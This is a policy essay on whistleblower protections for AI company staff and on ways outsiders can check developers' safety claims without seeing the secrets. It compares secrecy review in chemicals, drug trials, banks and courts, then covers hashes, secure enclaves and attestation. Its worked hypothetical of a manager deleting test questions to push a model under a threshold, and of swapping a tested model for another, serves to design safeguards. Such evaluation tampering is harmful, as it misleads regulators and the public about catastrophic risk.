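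In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. According to Sayidali and colleagues, this gave the idea its best chance of a vote. That October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version of the bill passed by the full House with the one passed by the Senate Armed Services Committee. The two chambers must agree on a single text before any of it can become law.

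The Great American AI Act, a wide-ranging bipartisan draft, also includes whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues welcome it with more reservations and still consider Grassley's bill the strongest proposal. None of these measures appears to have become law by early December 2026.

### One test result under each law

The table applies these laws to the employee with the biology result, who is responsible for assessing catastrophic risks and does not suspect a violation. The DTSA and Article 5 of the trade secrets directive would protect her only from trade secret claims, while the other laws deal mainly with retaliation or restrictive contracts. "Not listed" means the law does not name that recipient as someone she can tell, although she may be free to tell them for other reasons. Each row assumes she works where the law applies.

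| Law | Her manager | Her lawyer | A regulator | An outside evaluator | A journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTSA immunity | Not listed, but telling a manager who may see the result is not misappropriation | Unsettled: she may be investigating whether there was a violation | No, unless she suspects a violation | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Not listed | Yes: the attorney general or a federal authority | No, unless it is a federal authority | No |
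| New York's general law | Yes | Not listed | Yes, usually after trying to tell the employer | No | No |
| SEC rule | Not listed | Not listed | No, unless she suspects a securities violation | No | No |
| EU trade secrets directive, Article 5 | Telling a manager who may see the result is not misappropriation | Unsettled, but probably yes | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Unsettled: yes if a breach is very likely | Not listed | Unsettled: yes if a breach is very likely | No | Unsettled: needs a likely breach, and an imminent danger or failed report |
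| UK law | Yes, if the danger is "likely" | Yes, for legal advice | Unsettled: no regulator has general responsibility for AI | Unsettled: strict conditions | Unsettled: strict conditions |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Not listed | Yes, on the same condition | No | No |

Her manager is the safest person to tell, but the least useful if the company already knows about the result and plans to release the model. In California, she could then go to the attorney general. Consulting a lawyer first would be sensible, with little risk if she described the result in general terms and left the questions and answers at work.

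American law treats evaluators differently depending on who employs them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the US government, may well be a "federal authority" under SB 53. METR is not one, even if its staff understand an evaluation result better and have already signed an NDA with the company.

The employee does not need a whistleblower law to talk to METR if the company has authorised her to. But the extent of that permission can be unclear, as the dispute over Tomek Korbak's contacts with METR shows. A company could remove that uncertainty by stating in its agreement with an evaluator that any employee may discuss test results with the evaluator's staff. The results would remain confidential, and the employee would not have to decide whether the danger was substantial, specific or likely before mentioning it.

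## How can outsiders check a claim without the secret being published?

A developer can show its evidence to someone who promises to keep it secret, or use cryptography to prove a narrow fact about it. Other industries have long used the first approach, and their experience suggests that companies claim less secrecy when they have to justify each claim to someone who can reject it. Cryptography can show that a test has not changed or which model was tested, but it can't show whether the test was good.

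The table shows who checks secrecy claims in several other fields.

| | Who sees the secret | Who can reject a claim of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace chemicals (US) | Clinicians, employees and their representatives with a health need; the regulator | The regulator, then a review commission |
| Fracking ingredients (most US states) | Often nobody outside the industry | In theory some state regulators |
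| Industrial chemicals (US) | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | EPA, then a court |
| Clinical trials (EU) | The medicines regulator; the public sees a redacted version | The regulator, then a court |
| Banks (US) | Government examiners | Nobody needs to, since a bank cannot keep its records from examiners |
| Source code in criminal trials (US) | Defence lawyers and experts, if the judge orders it | The judge |
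| Automated decisions about a person (EU) | The data protection authority or a court | The same authority or court |

### Chemicals in the workplace

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lets manufacturers leave a chemical's identity off its safety data sheet if they can support a trade secret claim. They must still describe the chemical's properties and effects and say that they have withheld its name. The safety information company ILPI reproduces the current rule, which sets out how people can get the name.

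In a medical emergency, the manufacturer has to tell the treating clinician the chemical's name immediately and can ask for a confidentiality agreement later. At other times, a health professional, an exposed employee or the employee's representative can ask for the name in writing. They must explain their health need, say why other information would not meet it, and agree to keep the name confidential. A manufacturer that refuses has 30 days to give its reasons, with evidence that the name is a trade secret.

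The person can then take the refusal to OSHA. Even if the manufacturer proves that the name is a trade secret, OSHA can penalise it for withholding the name if the person has a legitimate need and can protect the information. If the manufacturer contests the penalty, a judge can examine the evidence in private. However, the rule never requires a manufacturer to reveal a secret process.

Employees gained some of this access through a lawsuit by the United Steelworkers union. An appeals court upheld most of the original rule but told OSHA to reconsider its definition of a trade secret and employees' access to secrets. OSHA (1985) changed the rule in response.

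Under a similar rule for AI, a biosecurity researcher could ask a developer how it scored its 300 biology questions, after explaining why the published summary was not enough. She could not publish the developer's reply, but she could use it to judge whether the developer's conclusion followed from the test. A legislature would have to decide who could ask, because almost anyone could claim to be at risk from a catastrophe, whereas it is fairly clear which workers a chemical might harm.

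### What fracking companies withheld

More than 20 American states have companies report their fracking chemicals to FracFocus, an online registry, usually with little oversight of trade secret claims. Underhill, Allison and colleagues (2024), in *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids*, found that the share of forms with at least one secret ingredient rose from 79.3% in 2014 to 87.5% in 2022. The weight of secret ingredients roughly quadrupled, to 2.96 billion pounds a year. But companies were also using more fluid per well and claiming secrecy more often for the sand-like grains that hold cracks open, which are much heavier than the other ingredients.

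Other figures are far lower, apparently because they count ingredient entries instead of forms. Inside Climate News' *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?* reports a Harvard study that found a withholding rate of 16.5% between 2013 and April 2015, up from 11% in an earlier EPA analysis. If a company keeps three of the 20 entries on a form secret, it has withheld 15% of the entries, but a count of forms with any withheld entry would still include that form. According to Harvard Law School's *Disclosures on fracking lacking, study finds*, the researchers had expected disclosure to improve as states began requiring it.

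Companies had a plausible reason for secrecy. If a form listed the ingredients of a corrosion inhibitor next to its brand name, a competitor could copy the product. FracFocus therefore developed a format that lists the products separately from all the ingredients, so that readers cannot tell which ingredients belong to which product. In the Harvard study's early data, withholding was more than 75% lower when companies reported ingredients this way.

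FracFocus made separate lists the default in 2016, though companies could still use the old format. *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18* (Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi, 2020) examined 108,137 forms to see whether the change worked.

| Forms that withheld at least one ingredient | Separate lists | Ingredients listed by product |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the registry | 56% | 91% |
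| July to September 2016 | 76% | 93% |
| October to December 2018 | 88% | 85% |

The advantage of separate lists disappeared within about two years. Only 1,036 forms had used them in the earlier version, and the companies that chose them were probably already more willing to disclose. Once the format became the default, less willing companies used it too and kept withholding ingredients.

In California, by contrast, none of the 370 forms in the new version withheld an ingredient. This may be because California required companies to report every ingredient to the state, even if they claimed it as a trade secret. A company has less to gain from leaving an ingredient off the public registry if it must disclose that ingredient to a regulator anyway. California's forms also all used separate lists, but that is a less likely explanation, because all of Virginia's forms did too and 49% of them withheld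 something.

People who lived near the wells often could not contest a secrecy claim. *Legal Fractures in Chemical Disclosure Laws*, a 2013 report from Harvard, gives the example of a property owner who wants more information about a nearby well. FracFocus could refuse her request because it was not subject to public records laws, and she could not challenge the claim through the state unless the company had also reported to the state.

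An AI developer could also use separate lists, for instance by naming its elicitation techniques without saying which it used in each test. This would make its methods harder to copy. But the fracking data suggest that many developers would still withhold the techniques if they could do so without consequence.

### How often do companies overclaim?

The fracking figures count companies' secrecy claims but don't measure how many were justified. The best evidence on that comes from the Toxic Substances Control Act, under which American companies send EPA information about industrial chemicals. *Worse than we thought*, by Richard Denison, a scientist at the advocacy group Environmental Defense Fund, summarises a 1992 study that EPA commissioned. It reports that in 1990 EPA challenged every secrecy claim in a batch of health and safety submissions, and the companies withdrew or narrowed all of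 them.

One company reported that a chemical might pose a substantial risk, but kept its own name and the chemical's name secret. It said it wanted to avoid "premature and possibly unnecessary concern" while it did more research, which is a worry about embarrassment rather than competition.

The batch was not typical of all secrecy claims, because the law largely excluded health and safety studies from protection. A company may also drop a valid claim if defending it costs more than the secret is worth. In 2005 the GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, similarly found that companies withdrew nearly all the claims EPA challenged, but EPA challenged only about 14 a year and chose ones it already suspected. By comparison, about 95% of notices for new chemicals contained some confidential information.

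Companies claimed secrecy much less often when they had to justify it up front. In 1988 they made only 23 trade secret claims in more than 70,000 forms for the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of pollution. Each claim needed evidence and a senior official's signature, and a false claim could lead to penalties. The inventory also allowed secrecy for fewer kinds of information, so the evidence requirement cannot explain the whole difference. But secrecy claims also rose under the Toxic Substances Control Act after EPA stopped requiring evidence with each claim in 1982. About 70% of notices for new chemicals kept the chemical's identity secret while the requirement was in force, compared with 92% by 1990.

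Since 2016, Congress has required EPA to review many more confidentiality claims. EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* shows that the agency had made final decisions in 10,693 cases by April 2025. In 28% of these cases, it rejected every claim it reviewed, and in another 11% it rejected some. These figures are a better guide to overclaiming than the handful of earlier challenges, although EPA can also reject a claim because the company did not send enough evidence.

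EPA is supposed to decide cases within 90 days, but 17,364 were still waiting. AI laws would produce far fewer documents because they apply to only a few large developers. A small office with staff who understand the tests could probably review every redaction in those developers' safety frameworks, as Hattingh's proposal would require.

The reviewer also has to ask a company that knows the secret to justify the secrecy claim. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit ruled that EPA could not require a business to defend the secrecy of a chemical whose identity the business did not know. The same problem would arise if a regulator asked a hospital to justify secrecy about a model it had bought from a developer.

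Secrecy claims can also last longer than necessary. Chemical industry representatives told GAO that they would not mind having to renew claims after five years or more, because old information often no longer needs protection. A shorter period might be reasonable for AI developers' commercial secrets.

### Drug trials, banks and DNA software

The European Medicines Agency goes furthest towards publication. Since October 2016 it has published many of the clinical trial reports that companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine. A company can propose redactions to protect commercial information, but the agency decides whether to accept them. In 2020, in *PTC Therapeutics v EMA*, the EU's Court of Justice let the agency release a trial report because the company had not explained specifically how releasing it would cause harm. The system depends on the agency having enough staff. The agency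 suspended most of this publication in 2018, while it was moving from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and resumed only in 2023.

American bank examiners can inspect a bank's internal records, but they tell the public little, and the bank itself may not reveal their findings without permission. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors about its safety and soundness, about three times the average for similar banks. The warnings did not get the bank to fix these serious problems in time, and because they were confidential, depositors could not use them to protect themselves. Depositors learned of the warnings only when the Federal Reserve published a review the following month.

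Bank examiners have good reason to keep their warnings about a bank secret, because publishing them could cause a panic that makes the bank fail. Publishing a warning that an AI developer has poor safeguards would not usually make its model more dangerous, unless the warning revealed a weakness attackers could use. AI examiners could therefore publish more of their conclusions than bank examiners do, even if they kept the evidence secret.

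In criminal trials, evidence from secret software can help send someone to prison. New York City's medical examiner used a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool to estimate whether a suspect's DNA was in a mixture. In 2016, a federal judge in *United States v. Johnson* ordered the laboratory to show the source code to the defence under a protective order, which barred the defence from sharing it. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program left some data out of its calculations without indicating that it had done so.

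The order let Johnson's lawyers question the evidence against him, but kept Adams from fully explaining the problem to other defendants. The judge lifted the order in October 2017 at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, which published the code. An evaluator who finds a flaw in a widely used safety test could also be kept from fully explaining it to others. A confidentiality agreement could let the evaluator warn everyone who relies on the test without publishing the questions.

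### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and Dun & Bradstreet replied that the logic was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, so CK sued again.

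The explanation CK had received also seemed to be wrong. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the information the company gave her suggested that her credit was very good, although the real assessment had led to her rejection. She could not find out why without seeing something the company wanted to keep secret.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in February 2025 that the EU's data protection law gives people like CK a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually used. The company does not have to publish its algorithm. The CJEU held that even handing over a complex formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it. It might be enough to tell CK how different personal data would have changed the result.

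If a company believes the explanation contains a trade secret, it has to show the alleged secret to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person can see. Austrian law had generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU held that a country cannot decide the outcome in advance by law.

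The company therefore cannot be the only judge of its own claim, whereas a developer that redacts a safety framework in California largely is. But the ruling applies to automated decisions about particular people, such as an AI system's refusal of a loan, and gives a researcher no right to see a test for biological weapons. CK also has to trust the authority's judgment about anything it decides not to show her.

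### Secure rooms

Outsiders can read documents in a secure room without taking copies, as Illinois's auditors may have to. This costs little and suits a short document, such as the redacted parts of a safety framework. The owner might put the text on a computer with no internet connection and ban phones.

Restricted inspection works less well for a large program or data set. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey murder case, the maker of a DNA analysis program wanted defence experts to inspect about 170,000 lines of code under tight restrictions. An appeals court ordered access under a protective order in 2021. An expert who can only read code may miss an error that would be obvious when the code is run.

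A visitor also sees only what the owner has put in the room, and might not notice if a developer supplied a tidied-up version of its test.

### Publishing a hash

A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. A common method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters however long the file is. Changing a single letter produces a completely different hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone with the file can calculate its hash, but nobody has found a practical way to recover a long, unpredictable file from its hash, or to make two files with the same hash.

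Suppose the company with the 300 biology questions promises extra safeguards if a model answers more than 35% correctly. On March 1, it publishes the hash of a file containing the questions, answers and scoring rules. In June, its new model answers 120 questions correctly, or 40%. A manager then deletes 40 of the questions the model got right, leaving 80 correct out of 260, or 31%. The company reports that the model is below the threshold.

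In September, an outside evaluator signs an NDA and receives the shortened file. Its hash does not match the one from March, so the evaluator knows that someone has changed the test. The evaluator can publish this fact without revealing any of the questions. If the company had handed over the original file, the hashes would have matched and the evaluator could have rerun the test.

The company should add a long random number to the file before calculating the hash. Otherwise, outsiders could work out the contents of a short or predictable file. If the file contained only a whole-number percentage score, for example, anyone could calculate the hashes of all 101 possible scores and see which one matched. When the company later shows someone the file, it also reveals the random number. The company has to publish the hash somewhere that it cannot quietly edit, such as a government register.

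A developer could also publish a separate hash for each question, each computed with its own random number. It could then reveal one question and prove that the question came from the original test, while keeping the other 299 secret. If outsiders chose ten questions at random for the developer to reveal, they could also check the quality of those questions. This check would be rough, because if 30 of the 300 questions had wrong answers, a sample of ten would miss all of them about a third of the time. The developer would also have to replace the revealed questions, and might refuse to reveal dangerous ones.

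The same method would work for a confidential part of a model specification or for a redacted document. If California made developers publish the hash of the unredacted safety framework they must keep, the attorney general could check in 2030 that a developer had handed over the text from 2026. METR could likewise publish the hash of its unredacted report on Anthropic. If Anthropic ever showed the report to the House of Commons committee, its members could confirm that they had the full text.

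A hash doesn't show whether the file is any good, since a test with 300 easy or irrelevant questions would have a valid hash too. Nor does it prove that the company ran the test, reported the score honestly or trained its model to follow the specification. A company could also publish hashes of 20 different tests and later mention only the one with the best result, unless it had to account for all of them.

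### Secure enclaves

Evaluators often must either send their secret questions to the developer's computers or persuade the developer to hand over its model. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the computer's owner, can avoid both. The hardware can also sign a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software running inside.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a 2024 pilot by the nonprofit OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. It had five main steps:

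1. Each side stored its secret on its own server, along with a fake version in the same format.
2. A researcher used the fake versions to write the code for the evaluation.
3. Both sides read and approved the code, and could check the enclave's attestation.
4. Each side sent its real secret to the enclave in encrypted form, and the enclave ran the code.
5. The researcher received the results, and the enclave shut down and deleted what remained.

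The pilot used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows from a public set of biology questions as stand-ins for the real secrets. The process took 28 minutes. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and the people on the call spent the rest agreeing on what to run. A real test would be much larger and would probably take longer than a single call to approve.

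OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later use of its software with real secrets, in which two organisations tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from the benchmarking group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

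The announcement gives no scores, so the main result is that the companies' lawyers and security staff accepted the arrangement and the tests ran. This is still useful because the arrangement kept Google DeepMind from training on the questions, and the evaluators did not have to risk their own trade secrets. If Epoch AI had been able to test o3 this way, OpenAI would not have needed to see even the problem statements in the held-back set. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that use private data and plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

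Enclaves replace some trust in people with trust in hardware. Trask and colleagues relied on services from Nvidia and Microsoft to check the attestation, and they note that researchers have found ways to extract information from earlier enclaves. Linking many chips together, as a large model requires, could create new leaks. The Gemini tests ran on Google's own cloud. The enclave is supposed to protect the questions even there, but Google is best placed to tamper with the machines because it owns them.

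Secrecy on both sides also makes mistakes harder to find. If Google DeepMind cannot see the questions or responses, it cannot point out errors in the answer key, such as the many that FrontierMath apparently had. The evaluator cannot look inside the model to see why it failed. If both sides approve a badly designed test, the enclave will still run it as approved.

### Proving which model gave an answer

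A developer could pass a test with a cautious model and then sell a different one. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a way for users to check that they are getting the tested model. The developer uploads the model's weights and the auditor uploads the test to an enclave, which runs the test and publishes a single score. An attestation ties this score to the hashes of the model and the test. When a user later queries the model in an enclave, the answer comes with a new attestation linking it to the same model and score. The user can verify this without seeing the weights or the test.

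In this design the enclave may have to test a compressed copy of the model because the full one is too large. It can prove that the copy came from the full model, but compression might change how the model answers some questions, including dangerous ones. A single score also does not show which questions the model failed. Each time the developer updates the model, its hash changes, so someone has to run the test again.

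The proof covers only what is inside the enclave. If a developer adds a safety filter or a system prompt outside it, a user cannot tell from the attestation whether that filter or prompt has changed. Including the system prompt in the attestation would let readers of Grok's published prompts confirm that xAI was using them.

Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove mathematically that a model with a particular hash produced an answer, without revealing the weights or requiring outsiders to trust a chip. Producing the proof takes far more computing power than producing the answer, so the method is hard to use for every reply from a large model.

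With all of these technical methods, someone has to specify the question in advance. METR could have used them to confirm the benchmark scores in its study of Anthropic, but not to replace its interviews with staff or to find out whether Anthropic had kept a worrying test out of the enclave.
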